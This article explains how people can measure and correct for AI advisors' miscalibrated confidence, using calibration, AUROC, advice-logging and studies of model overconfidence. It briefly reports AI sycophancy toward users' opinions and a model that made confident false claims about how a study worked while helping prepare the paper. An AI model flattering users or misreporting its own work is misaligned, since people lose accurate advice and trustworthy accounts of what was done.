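# How People Learn and Correct for the Systematic Biases of AI Advisors

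## What correcting for an advisor involves

An AI advisor is a system that gives a person an answer, an estimate or a recommendation, which the person may use or ignore. Some advisors are general, like chatbots, and others are narrower, like cancer-risk calculators. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022) examined how one such calculator influenced British family doctors. AI advisors often err in a regular way. Their stated confidence is too high or too low, or their estimates repeatedly fall on the same side of the truth. A person who knows the pattern can allow for it, so a regular error does less harm than an erratic one.

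If an assistant labels its answers "90% sure" but only 75% of them are right, a user who believes the label will accept too many of them. Once the user learns that the label means 75%, the overconfidence does very little harm, because the assistant is still worth consulting for anyone who does worse alone.

To correct for an advisor, the user has to find out that the advisor's stated confidence is off, learn by how much and in which direction, and apply that correction to each new answer. Then she has to combine the corrected advice with her own opinion.

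### The advice-taking experiment

Much of the evidence on how people use advice comes from one laboratory procedure, called the judge-advisor system. A participant gives an answer, sees an advisor's answer, and may then revise her own. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a typical AI version, in which participants read a profile of a person, make a yes-or-no prediction, read an AI's prediction with its explanation, and predict again.

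When the answers are numbers, researchers summarise the revision as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a user expects a job to take 40 days, the assistant estimates 60, and she settles on 46. She has moved 6 of the 20 days between the two estimates, so the weight she gave the advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it outright. If she and the advisor are equally accurate and err independently, the sensible weight is about 0.5. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled data from 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39. The literature calls this shortfall egocentric discounting. The doctors whom Pálfi and colleagues studied did not show it, giving the calculator about as much weight as their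 own judgement.

The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, so *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) excludes such cases. Researchers usually score a move away from the advice as 0, as if the participant had ignored it. Averages can also mislead. Love, Gronau and colleagues (*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, 2024) point out that someone who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it fully the other 30% has a mean weight of 0.3 without ever compromising between the advice and their own estimate.

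For yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, researchers can't measure how far an answer moves toward the advice, so they count how often people follow wrong advice (over-reliance) and how often they reject right advice (under-reliance).

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A calibrated advisor is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. An advisor is overconfident if its stated confidence regularly exceeds its accuracy, and underconfident if it regularly falls short. The example assistant, with 90% stated confidence and 75% accuracy, is overconfident by 15 points. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) computed this signed gap for AI models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on some kinds of question, while Claude Opus 4.6 was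 underconfident on all four kinds. So a user can't just assume that an AI is overconfident and discount its stated confidence.

Discrimination is how well an advisor's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. An advisor can be good at this and badly calibrated. Picture two versions of the example assistant. Both answer 100 questions, get 75 right, and average 90% confidence:

- The flat version attaches "90%" to every answer.
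- The graded version attaches "98%" to 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and "78%" to the other 40, of which only 18 are right.

The graded version is badly calibrated. Its "78%" answers are right 45% of the time. But a user can easily correct for this by reading 98 as 95 and 78 as 45, and she then knows which answers to rely on. With the flat version, she can read every 90 as 75, which makes it perfectly calibrated but gives her no hint about which 25 answers are wrong. An assistant that attached "75%" to everything from the start would have the same defect and still pass any calibration test. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes this point with a constant confidence of 0.6.

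The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains as a bet. Someone draws one right and one wrong answer at random and bets that the right one carries the higher confidence. The AUROC is how often the bet wins, counting ties as half a win, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is perfect separation. The graded version scores 0.82 and the flat version 0.5. Relabelling the confidence levels doesn't change the AUROC if the answers stay in the same order, so a user who translates an advisor's confidence can fix its calibration but can't improve its discrimination. To do that, she would need other information, such as her own knowledge of the subject.

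Both situations occur in practice. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports models from several families whose confidence was poorly calibrated but separated right from wrong answers well. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports the opposite problem. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated its confidence on mathematics problems before solving them, its AUROC was 0.500, exactly chance, compared with 0.791 when it stated its confidence afterward.

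Yona and colleagues report that most published AUROC values for factual questions lie between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model that, like the example assistant, gets 25% of its answers wrong. Its AUROC was 0.71, and a user who wanted to cut the errors to 5% by discarding low-confidence answers would also have to discard 52% of the right ones.

### Three kinds of tendency

Miscalibrated confidence is only one kind of systematic error an advisor can make. It affects the confidence stated with an answer, and correcting for it means translating that confidence into how likely the answer is to be right.

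Users can correct a constant error in an assistant's numerical estimates by adjusting the estimates themselves. If its time estimates are 10 days too short on average, the user can add 10 days. Trusting the assistant less only reduces the error: a user whose own estimates are right on average, and who gives the raw advice half the weight, will still be 5 days short on average. Human forecasters also produce biased figures, sometimes for good reason. Goodwin (1996), in *Statistical correction of judgmental point forecasts and decisions*, notes that when errors in one direction lead to larger losses than errors in the other, what an organisation calls a forecast is really a decision, because the person who chose it was trying to limit those losses.

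The remaining tendency is sycophancy, or leaning toward the user's own opinion. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants discuss a donation with a chatbot or another person. Participants rated the chatbots as more sycophantic than the human advisors, and also as more rational and trustworthy. Human advisors also lean toward the opinions of the people they advise, and *Do we advise as one likes?* attributes their persistence in doing so to a confirmation bias in how they learn from feedback.

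No fixed adjustment corrects for leaning, because the error depends on what the user has already revealed. Suppose a user is right 60% of the time and tells the assistant her answer first, and the assistant agrees in 95% of the cases where she is right and 70% of those where she is wrong. Agreement then raises her chance of being right from 60% to only 67%, while disagreement cuts it to 20%. She should therefore give disagreement much more weight than agreement. Experiments that prepare the advisor's output in advance, as *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) did, can't observe leaning.

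### Four responses, and what each looks like in data

A user who sees "90% sure" can treat the answer as 90% likely to be right. She can recalibrate, reading the 90% as the 75% that the assistant's track record supports. She can down-weight the assistant, relying less on all its answers without correcting for the direction of its error. Or she can anchor on the advice, which means that just seeing an answer moves her toward it more than its information value justifies. Anchoring is more an influence than a chosen strategy, and it can affect someone who is also trying to recalibrate.

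For questions with a right answer, a formula in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) shows what these responses are worth:

final accuracy = pH × pAI + pH × (1 − pAI) × (1 − FAR) + (1 − pH) × pAI × HR

Here pH and pAI are the accuracies of the human and the AI. HR, the hit rate, is the share of cases in which the user switches to right advice when her own answer is wrong. FAR, the false-alarm rate, is the share in which she switches to wrong advice when her own answer is right. Now give the graded assistant to a user who is right on 60% of the questions, including 60% of those where its confidence is low:

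| What the user does | HR | FAR | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the assistant | 0% | 0% | 60 |
| Takes its confidence at face value, so always follows it | 100% | 100% | 75 |
| Down-weights it, following it on a random half of the questions | 50% | 50% | 67.5 |
| Recalibrates, following it only at "98%" | 76% | 12% | 81 |
| Recalibrates, but drifts to its answer on a quarter of the rest | 82% | 34% | 79.5 |

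Down-weighting the assistant's advice hurts this user more than simply believing it, because the assistant performs better than she does. Down-weighting lowers both rates, whereas recalibrating widens the gap between them. Anchoring barely changes the total here but nearly triples the false alarms, so false alarms are a better measure for detecting it.

Many experiments report a coarser measure, how often people follow the advisor. This measure doesn't distinguish recalibration from down-weighting when the advisor is overconfident, since both reduce it. It does when the advisor is underconfident, because a user who recalibrates should follow the advisor more and a user who down-weights will follow it less. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had participants identify cities from photographs with an AI that was always right 70%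 of the time and whose confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%. Without help, participants behaved much as if they took the scores at face value, adopting the advice at rates of 40%, 57% and 70%. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants about the miscalibration and gave them feedback. Participants then down-weighted the underconfident AI. Their average trust rating for its predictions fell from 4.99 to 4.42, though its accuracy had not changed and the right correction was upward.

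A finer method is to estimate the whole curve from stated confidence to the accuracy that the user attributes to the advisor. Li and Steyvers had 200 people judge, 50 times each, whether an AI's answer was right, with nothing to go on but its stated confidence. They modelled perceived accuracy v as a function of stated confidence c:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

The intercept b is baseline trust and the slope w is sensitivity to the advisor's confidence. A user who takes that confidence at face value has b = 0 and w = 1. Knowing that an advisor's 90% means 75% does not determine what its 60% means. In odds, 90% is 9 to 1 and 75% is 3 to 1, so a user can get from one to the other by dividing the odds by three (b of about −1.1) or by taking their square root (w = 0.5). Dividing turns 60% into 33%, while taking the square root turns it into 55%. The task also leaves out the final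 step of correction, since participants had no useful answer of their own to combine with the AI's.

*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) had 89 participants judge the direction of moving dots with advice from seven artificial advisers. The study separately varied the advisers' accuracy, their average confidence and how closely their confidence tracked their accuracy. Two advisers were as accurate as the participant, but one was 20 points more confident and the other 20 points less. A user who fully recalibrated would give both the same weight. Participants rescaled the advisers' confidence, but by less than the optimum, so they moved further toward the more confident adviser.

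Numerical estimates allow a similar separation, if researchers look beyond the average weight of advice. Suppose the earlier user, who expects 40 days and sees 60, knows that the assistant underestimates by 10 days. She corrects the advice to 70 and averages that with her own estimate to get 55. Her measured weight of advice is 0.75, which suggests heavy trust, though she gave the corrected advice only half the weight. Had her first estimate been 54, she would have ended at 62, beyond the advice, with a weight of 1.33. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) truncates such ratios to between 0 and 1, so it would record her weight as 1, as if she had adopted the advice unchanged.

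A plot that Love and colleagues use would avoid the confusion. It shows the change from first to final estimate against the difference between the advice and the first estimate. Someone who averages their first estimate with the raw advice produces a line of slope 0.5 through the origin. Giving the advice less weight flattens the line. The user who adds 10 days to the advice before averaging keeps the slope of 0.5, but her line crosses the vertical axis at 5 days.

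Anchoring on the advice is hard to isolate in the standard procedure because participants give their own estimate before they see the advice. That estimate can also act as an anchor, and Pálfi and colleagues list this among the explanations for people's reluctance to move from it. To detect an anchoring effect of the advice, researchers need a comparison with people who never saw it or with advice that participants know is worthless.

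## Measuring how over- or underconfident an assistant is

To find out how often an assistant is right when it says it is 90% sure, a user has to keep a log. Each time she asks a question whose answer she will eventually learn, she writes down the assistant's answer and stated confidence before she knows whether the answer is right, and she adds the outcome later. If she fills in the log from memory instead, she will probably include the memorable failures and forget the ordinary successes, and almost any assistant will look overconfident.

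Many assistants don't give a numerical confidence level unless the user asks for one. ffrench-Constant and colleagues added the same request to every question. It asked for a probability between 0 and 100 and explained that 50 meant a coin flip and 25 meant a blind guess among four options. They scored a refusal as a random guess at 25%, because leaving refusals out would make models that decline the hard questions look better than they are. Someone keeping a private log of an assistant's answers also needs to word the request the same way each time and have a rule for scoring non-answers.

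The next step is to group the answers by stated confidence and compare each group with the share that was right. Here is an invented log of 100 answers from an assistant that uses only three confidence levels:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 5 points |
| 70% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 10 points |
| 90% | 40 | 30 | 75% | 15 points |

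The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which averages the gaps and gives each group a weight equal to its share of the answers:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |average stated confidence − share right|

For this log that is 0.2 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 15 = 11 points.

The ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. If the assistant had got 16 of its 20 "60%" answers right, it would have been 20 points underconfident at that level. The ECE would have risen to 14 points, while the average signed gap would have fallen to 6. So the user should keep the signed gap for each confidence level as well as the ECE. Even a perfectly calibrated assistant with these same three groups would have an ECE of 5 or 6 points on average by chance, since it would seldom get exactly 36 of its 40 "90%" answers right.

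The choice of confidence bands also affects the result. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, used ten equal bands plus an eleventh for answers stated at exactly 100%. The Brier score, which uses no bands, is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25, and the invented log scores 0.234, which is only slightly better.

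### How many answers it takes

A calibrated assistant would get about 36 of 40 "90%" answers right, and it would get 30 or fewer right less than 1% of the time. So the user can be fairly sure that the 90% label is too high. She can be much less sure about the 70% label, since a calibrated assistant would get 24 or fewer of 40 right more than 10% of the time.

A standard formula gives the number of answers she needs at one confidence level:

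n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here p₀ is the stated confidence and p₁ is the true accuracy. The 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% in a one-sided test, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of catching a real gap. For answers stated at 90%, the user needs about 33 answers to detect a true accuracy of 75%, about 69 to detect 80%, and about 250 to detect 85%. Results are noisier at lower confidence levels, so detecting a 10-point gap takes about 69 answers at 90% but 136 at 70%.

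If the assistant gives 33 answers at 90% confidence, she should become suspicious when 26 or fewer are right. A calibrated assistant would score that low about 4% of the time. One that is really right 75% of the time would do so about three times in four, slightly less often than the formula predicts, because the formula is an approximation.

It is easier to detect a gap between an assistant's confidence and its accuracy than to measure the gap's size. If 25 of the 33 answers were right, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 87%, so the right correction might be anywhere from 3 to 30 points. The answers also have to be independent. Ten answers that all rest on one misreading in one conversation provide about as much information as a single answer.

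Suppose a casual user asks five questions a week whose answers she later learns, and the assistant gives a third of its answers at 90% confidence. She would need about 20 weeks to detect the large gap and nearly three years to detect the small one. Keeping a log can therefore protect her against gross overconfidence, but she would take too long to find out whether answers given at 90% are right only 85% of the time. Fortunately, a 5-point error rarely changes a decision. In an organisation, fifty employees who each log five answers a week could detect the small gap in about three weeks, if they use the same assistant for similar work.

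### From a log to a correction

Where a group has enough answers, the user can read the correction straight from the table. For confidence levels she has seldom seen, she needs a curve. The formula that Li and Steyvers fitted to people's beliefs about an advisor also works for what the advisor's record supports:

log-odds(true accuracy) = b + w × log-odds(stated confidence)

The log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). Users' own b and w can change with experience, but the values here come only from the logged data.

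The invented assistant is right 75% of the time at 90% and 60% of the time at 70%. In log-odds, 90% is 2.197 and 75% is 1.099, while 70% is 0.847 and 60% is 0.405. So:

w = (1.099 − 0.405) / (2.197 − 0.847) ≈ 0.51

b = 0.405 − 0.51 × 0.847 ≈ −0.03

Dividing the odds by three and taking their square root both turn 90% into 75%. At 70%, dividing by three gives 44%, while the square root gives 60%, which matches the log, so the square root is the better fit. This assistant's confidence is too extreme, and the correction pulls it toward 50%.

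The alternative most people would think of is to knock 15 points off everything:

| Stated confidence | Corrected by the formula | Flat 15-point cut |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% | 45% |
| 70% | 60% | 55% |
| 90% | 75% | 75% |
| 95% | 81% | 80% |
| 99% | 91% | 84% |

The flat cut lowers the Brier score of the invented log from 0.234 to 0.224, which is most of the improvement the formula achieves (0.221). It does harm at the bottom of the scale, where a user who reads 60% as 45% on a yes-or-no question will choose the opposite of the assistant's answer, even though the assistant is right more often than not. The flat cut would be adequate for someone who acts only on answers above 80%.

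When the assistant states many different confidence levels, a logistic regression of whether each answer was right on the log-odds of its stated confidence gives b and w. Log-odds are undefined at 100%, so the user should either enter those answers as 99% or track them separately, as Michael and colleagues did.

### How miscalibrated assistants are now

Language models were overconfident in 2025. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports that five models stated more than 90% confidence on most of 10,000 reasoning problems, even though some models were far more accurate than others. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that their stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy was 79%.

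More recent models vary widely in calibration. In tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, ECE ranged from about 7 points for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to 34 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had an ECE of 5 points.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested flagship models from six companies on 41 questions about a folder of synthetic financial documents, asking each question three times. One version of the folder held only the relevant documents, and the other also held irrelevant ones. With the clean folder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence on all 123 answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but 83% of the answers were right. Its user could correct for this just by learning to read 98% as roughly 82%.

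Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was almost perfectly calibrated on answers it gave with at least 90% confidence. Its stated confidence on these averaged 94.5%, and 94.8% were right. With the irrelevant documents added, its confidence averaged 93.5%, but only 88.9% were right. Answers it gave with 80% to 89% confidence were right only 65% of the time in both conditions, though these groups were small, with 20 and 26 answers. If the pattern holds, a user should take this model's 94% nearly at face value and cut its 86% by about 20 points, but would probably need a log of its past answers to discover this.

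Sánchez's numbers probably exaggerate the gaps somewhat. The automatic grader matched text, so it marked some right answers wrong because a date or company name appeared in an unexpected form. A more lenient matcher changed the grade of 46 of the nearly 1,500 answers from wrong to right. Confident wrong answers remained common under every scoring method Sánchez tried, though their share changed a lot.

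The largest gap comes from research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and to state its chance for each. The researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly formulated, which left 87. The model's average stated chance was 61.7%, but it resolved nine, or 10.3%.

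| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The recalibration formula corrects these forecasts fairly well, whereas subtracting a flat 15 points would not. Fitting it to the 50–59% and 80–89% rows gives w of about 1.7 and b of about −3.2. It then predicts 18% for the 70–79% row, where the model solved 17.6% of the problems. By this fit, a stated 80% corresponds to about a 31% chance of success. The fit is rough because the model solved only nine problems, but it shows that b and w can be very different from the invented assistant's values. The invented assistant's confidence was too extreme, while this model's is far too high throughout and, if anything, varies too little between problems. The model's ranking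 of the problems was still useful (the AUROC was 0.714). It solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70.

Part of this gap probably comes from how the problems were selected. The model chose them by its own estimates, and a list of the highest estimates will contain many overestimates. A mathematician who brought her own problems might have seen a smaller gap. But a manager who asks an assistant which of fifty tasks it can handle, and assigns it those, faces the same selection effect.

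Assistants also express confidence in words. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tests verbal confidence alongside percentages and the probability a model assigns to the word "true" when asked whether an answer is correct. For the verbal measure, models chose among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers spaced evenly between 0 and 1, so "high" counted as 83%. A user can avoid this conversion by grouping the answers in the log by phrase and noting how often, for example, the "fairly sure" ones are right.

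In their main experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared a model's confidence in an answer that appeared as its own with its confidence in the identical answer when it appeared in the user's message. They tested six open-weight models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Confidence was higher for the model's "own" answers by 16 points on the probability measure, 18 for percentages and 27 for phrases. GPT-5.2, a proprietary model, showed the same bias, with gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points. Sycophancy would produce the opposite result. The bias also means that an assistant's confidence is most inflated in ordinary chat, where it rates an answer it has just given.

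Some users check an assistant by asking the same question again to see whether the answer changes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested this on 48 graduate-level science questions, asking each one ten times. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent of three Claude models, with an average agreement of 94%, but its most common answer was right only 58% of the time. When at least eight of its ten answers agreed, the shared answer was wrong 36% of the time, compared with 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model. Repeating a question can reveal that an assistant is guessing at random, but not that it makes the same mistake each time.

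Most answers come with no stated confidence, so the only signal is that the assistant answered instead of admitting that it didn't know. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, uses difficult factual questions to test how often models give wrong answers when they could have declined to answer. The test's hallucination rate is the share of a model's non-correct responses that are wrong answers, as opposed to partial answers or refusals. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones. Models have improved quickly since then. On the harder current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right and has a net score (right minus wrong) of 67, so about 12% of its responses are wrong and its definite answers are right about 87% of the time. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination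 rate of just 4%. Even if it got only half the questions right, only 2% of its responses would be wrong.

Long write-ups are harder to score because a single report may contain dozens of claims with no stated confidence. Sánchez reports that Fable 5, while helping to prepare the paper, produced accurate tables from the result files but also made three false claims about how the study worked, in the same confident tone. When Sánchez checked the documents and objected, the model replied, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." One incident isn't enough to estimate how often such errors occur. The conjecture study found similar errors on a larger scale. Eight of the 100 problems on the model's list already had solutions, and the list wrongly described five of those as open.

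A user can still log write-ups if she breaks them into claims. She could check ten claims from each report and keep separate counts for figures and explanations, since Sánchez's case suggests that accurate figures are poor evidence that the explanation next to them is correct.

### When a record goes out of date

A new model version can make a log obsolete. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 answers more often when it is uncertain, and that its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. On the questions that ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote, the ECE halved between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, from 14 points to 7. A user who kept lowering the stated confidence after the update would have made the calibration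 worse, because Opus 4.6 was underconfident.

New versions now come out too quickly for the casual user, who needs 20 weeks, to finish a log for any one of them. Claude Fable 5.1 shared first place in Artificial Analysis's main index in September 2026, and Fable 5.2 was leading the company's knowledge test before the end of the year. An organisation can keep a set of questions with known answers and test each new version on them the day it is released. It has to replace the questions regularly, because a newer model may have seen the answers in training or may find them online.

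A record of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy in one subject can mislead in another, even if the model stays the same. Michael and colleagues tested this with a task in which only the difficulty changed. They gave models a person's sex and minimum age, and asked them to guess the age at death and state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supplied the true probabilities. For the one-year margin, the models stated 34% on average and the true figure was 10%. For the 20-year margin, they stated 81% and the true figure was 92%. The models adjusted their confidence too little for difficulty, so they were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard-easy effect. A user who logged only the easy version would learn to add 11 points, and would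 then wrongly raise the hard version's 34% to 45%.

In a work-like example from Sánchez's data, GPT-5.6 Sol, given the clean folder, was right on all 24 attempts at questions that needed two linked look-ups and on 14 of 21 attempts at questions that needed five. It stated at least 90% confidence every time. So a log should have a column for the kind of task, even though each kind then needs its own 33 answers. Splitting by difficulty is usually more useful than splitting by topic, because the stated confidence doesn't reflect difficulty.

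Changing the prompt can change an assistant's stated confidence without changing its accuracy. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) told three older models to answer as an expert or a layman, or as people of different races, genders and ages. The models' stated confidence followed stereotypes, while their accuracy stayed the same. A company that adds "you are a senior tax specialist" to its assistant's instructions may therefore need a new log, even if the assistant's answers stay the same.

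Even an update that makes an assistant more accurate can do harm. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed this with a game in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. Online workers decided whether box-like objects on an assembly line were defective, with recommendations from an AI called Marvin. Accepting a right recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Workers could also compute the answer themselves, which was always correct but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so always accepting its recommendations also earned nothing on average. Workers could only make money by learning where Marvin failed, for example on every object that was both blue and square.

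Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers updated Marvin to 85% accuracy. For some workers, Marvin was now wrong on only some of the objects it used to get wrong, such as small blue squares, and their performance improved. For others, its errors moved to objects it used to get right. These workers did worse than those whose AI stayed at 80%, because they had to learn the new pattern from expensive mistakes.

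A worker who has learned the old pattern perfectly accepts the AI's advice on 80% of rounds and earns an average of 3.2 cents per round. If the better AI errs on 15% of rounds, all involving objects on which she has learned to trust its advice, and she doesn't notice the change, her average falls to 0.2 cents.

The AI's errors in the game followed an unusually clear pattern, and the fourfold penalty made surprises more damaging, so the size of the effect won't carry over to office work, though the cause might. Bansal and colleagues also trained pairs of ordinary classifiers to predict reoffending, loan default and hospital deaths, the first of each pair on 200 examples and the second on 5,000. The second was always better overall, but it got wrong between 24% and 60% of the cases that the first had got right.

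## What users notice when they do not see outcomes

A log has to include outcomes, and users never learn the outcome of most advice. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, give several reasons. People mostly ask assistants about things they don't know, so they are badly placed to spot errors. Financial, dietary and career advice can take a long time to prove right or wrong. A job application can fail for many reasons besides the assistant's advice, and many questions about history, politics or personal relationships are never settled. Users still form an opinion of an assistant, based on its stated confidence, how its answers read, and whether it agrees with them.

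### Stated confidence

In the city-photo experiments whose adoption rates are given earlier, Li and colleagues also tested whether participants noticed the AI's miscalibration. The first experiment had 126 participants in three groups of 42. For each of ten photos, participants chose between New York, Chicago and San Francisco, saw the AI's choice and confidence, and chose again. They got no feedback on which answers were right. They then answered a survey question on whether the AI was unconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and judged 30 more photos, again without feedback.

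When the AI's confidence averaged 60%, 10 points below its accuracy, 12 of the 42 participants (29%) recognised that it was underconfident. When its confidence averaged 80%, 11 of 42 (26%) recognised that it was overconfident. Most participants in both groups thought the confidence was about right.

Users could hardly have done better, because they could only check how often the AI picked the same city as they did. People working alone got 65% of the photos right, so if their errors were independent of the AI's, the two would agree on about 51% of photos. An AI that was right 80% of the time would have agreed with them on 56%, and one that was right 60% of the time on 46%. Over ten photos, either difference amounts to half a match. The survey had three options, so someone guessing at random would have been right a third of the time.

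The mistake reduced how much participants benefited from the AI, though. Those with the calibrated AI improved their accuracy by 11.9 percentage points over their own first answers, compared with 7.2 points for the overconfident AI and 6.5 for the underconfident one. By the researchers' measures, over-reliance was 41% with the overconfident AI and 28% with the calibrated one, while under-reliance was 83% with the underconfident AI and 73% with the calibrated one. Average trust ratings didn't differ significantly between the three groups, which suggests that participants with the miscalibrated AIs didn't notice they were benefiting less.

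The second experiment, with 126 new participants, changed only the procedure for the first ten photos. Before starting, participants were told in writing whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and had to tick a box to confirm they understood. After each of the ten photos they learned whether their final answer was right, and after the tenth they learned the AI's overall accuracy. This time 76% recognised the underconfident AI and 74% the overconfident one.

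That improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because the survey asked people to repeat what the researchers had told them a few minutes earlier, and about a quarter still got it wrong. The ten outcomes can't have contributed much, because by the formula used earlier, detecting a 10-point gap at a stated confidence of 70% takes about 136 answers.

Knowing about the miscalibration didn't help participants get more photos right. With the overconfident AI, the adoption rate fell from 70% in the first experiment to 46%, well below the 59% for the equally accurate calibrated AI. Participants accepted wrong advice less often but also rejected right advice more often, and their accuracy gain (8.0 points) was not significantly different from that in the first experiment. With the underconfident AI, the adoption rate rose from 40% to 45% and the accuracy gain from 6.5 to 7.0 points, but neither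 change was significant.

The examples in the statements should have moved the two groups in opposite directions. The statement about the overconfident AI described an assistant that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Someone who took 20 points off the AI's 80% would get 60%, which is below people's accuracy without the AI, and would sensibly follow it less. The overall accuracy figure should have corrected this, if participants used it. The statement about the underconfident AI described an assistant that claims 70% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Anyone who applied that gap would have read 60% as 80% and followed the AI much more often than before.

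Because participants got the statement and the feedback together, it is unclear which raised detection and which lowered trust. The group with the calibrated AI also got both and saw it get three photos in ten wrong, but their trust in its predictions barely changed (from 5.17 to 5.01, not significant). Seeing errors therefore probably reduced trust less than the label "overconfident" or "unconfident" did, perhaps because, as Li and colleagues suggest, people judge a miscalibrated AI as they would an arrogant or hesitant colleague. An experiment with separate groups for the label alone and the feedback alone would settle the question. Another group could test whether a neutral wording ("when this AI says 60%, it is right 70% of the time") avoids the loss of trust.

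### Confidence in words

When an answer doesn't give its confidence as a percentage, users infer confidence from the wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) first examined the wording models produce by putting 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models available in 2023. Unless prompted to, the models used phrases expressing certainty or doubt in only about 6% of their answers. When prompted, most of the models used confident phrases more often than hedges, and 53% of the answers that sounded certain were right.

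They then showed 25 people 106 trivia questions about little-known capital cities. Participants saw only the opening words of the AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and had to choose between relying on the answer and looking it up later. They relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time, whether the opening was confident or plain (such as "The answer is"). When the opening hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

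So when an answer doesn't state a confidence level, users read it as certain. The models made plain statements by default, so users would have read certainty into almost everything. Newer models may hedge more often, but the finding about readers doesn't depend on the model. A user can correct for this by treating a plain answer as one with no stated confidence, and either asking for a percentage or assuming the assistant's average accuracy for that kind of question.

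Readers also contribute to the problem. Zhou and colleagues examined the human ratings that developers use to train models and found that raters were biased against text expressing uncertainty. Training on these ratings rewards a model for not expressing uncertainty.

The meaning of a phrase also depends on who uses it. In a follow-up study, *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), 50 people played the trivia game with two AI agents. One mixed confident phrases with moderate ones like "I'm pretty sure it's", and the other mixed the same moderate phrases with hedges. People relied on the moderate phrases about 5 points less often when they came from the more confident agent, and for "I'm pretty sure it's" the difference was 20 points. This is reasonable, because "pretty sure" is a warning when it comes from an assistant that normally claims to be certain. But it means that people may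 rely more on one assistant than another even when both use the same words with the same accuracy.

Some of the other influences on reliance in the same experiments are harder to justify. People relied more on "I'm happy to help! I believe the answer is B" than on the same sentence without the greeting. People are also more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, so a hedge that protects English speakers may do little for Japanese speakers.

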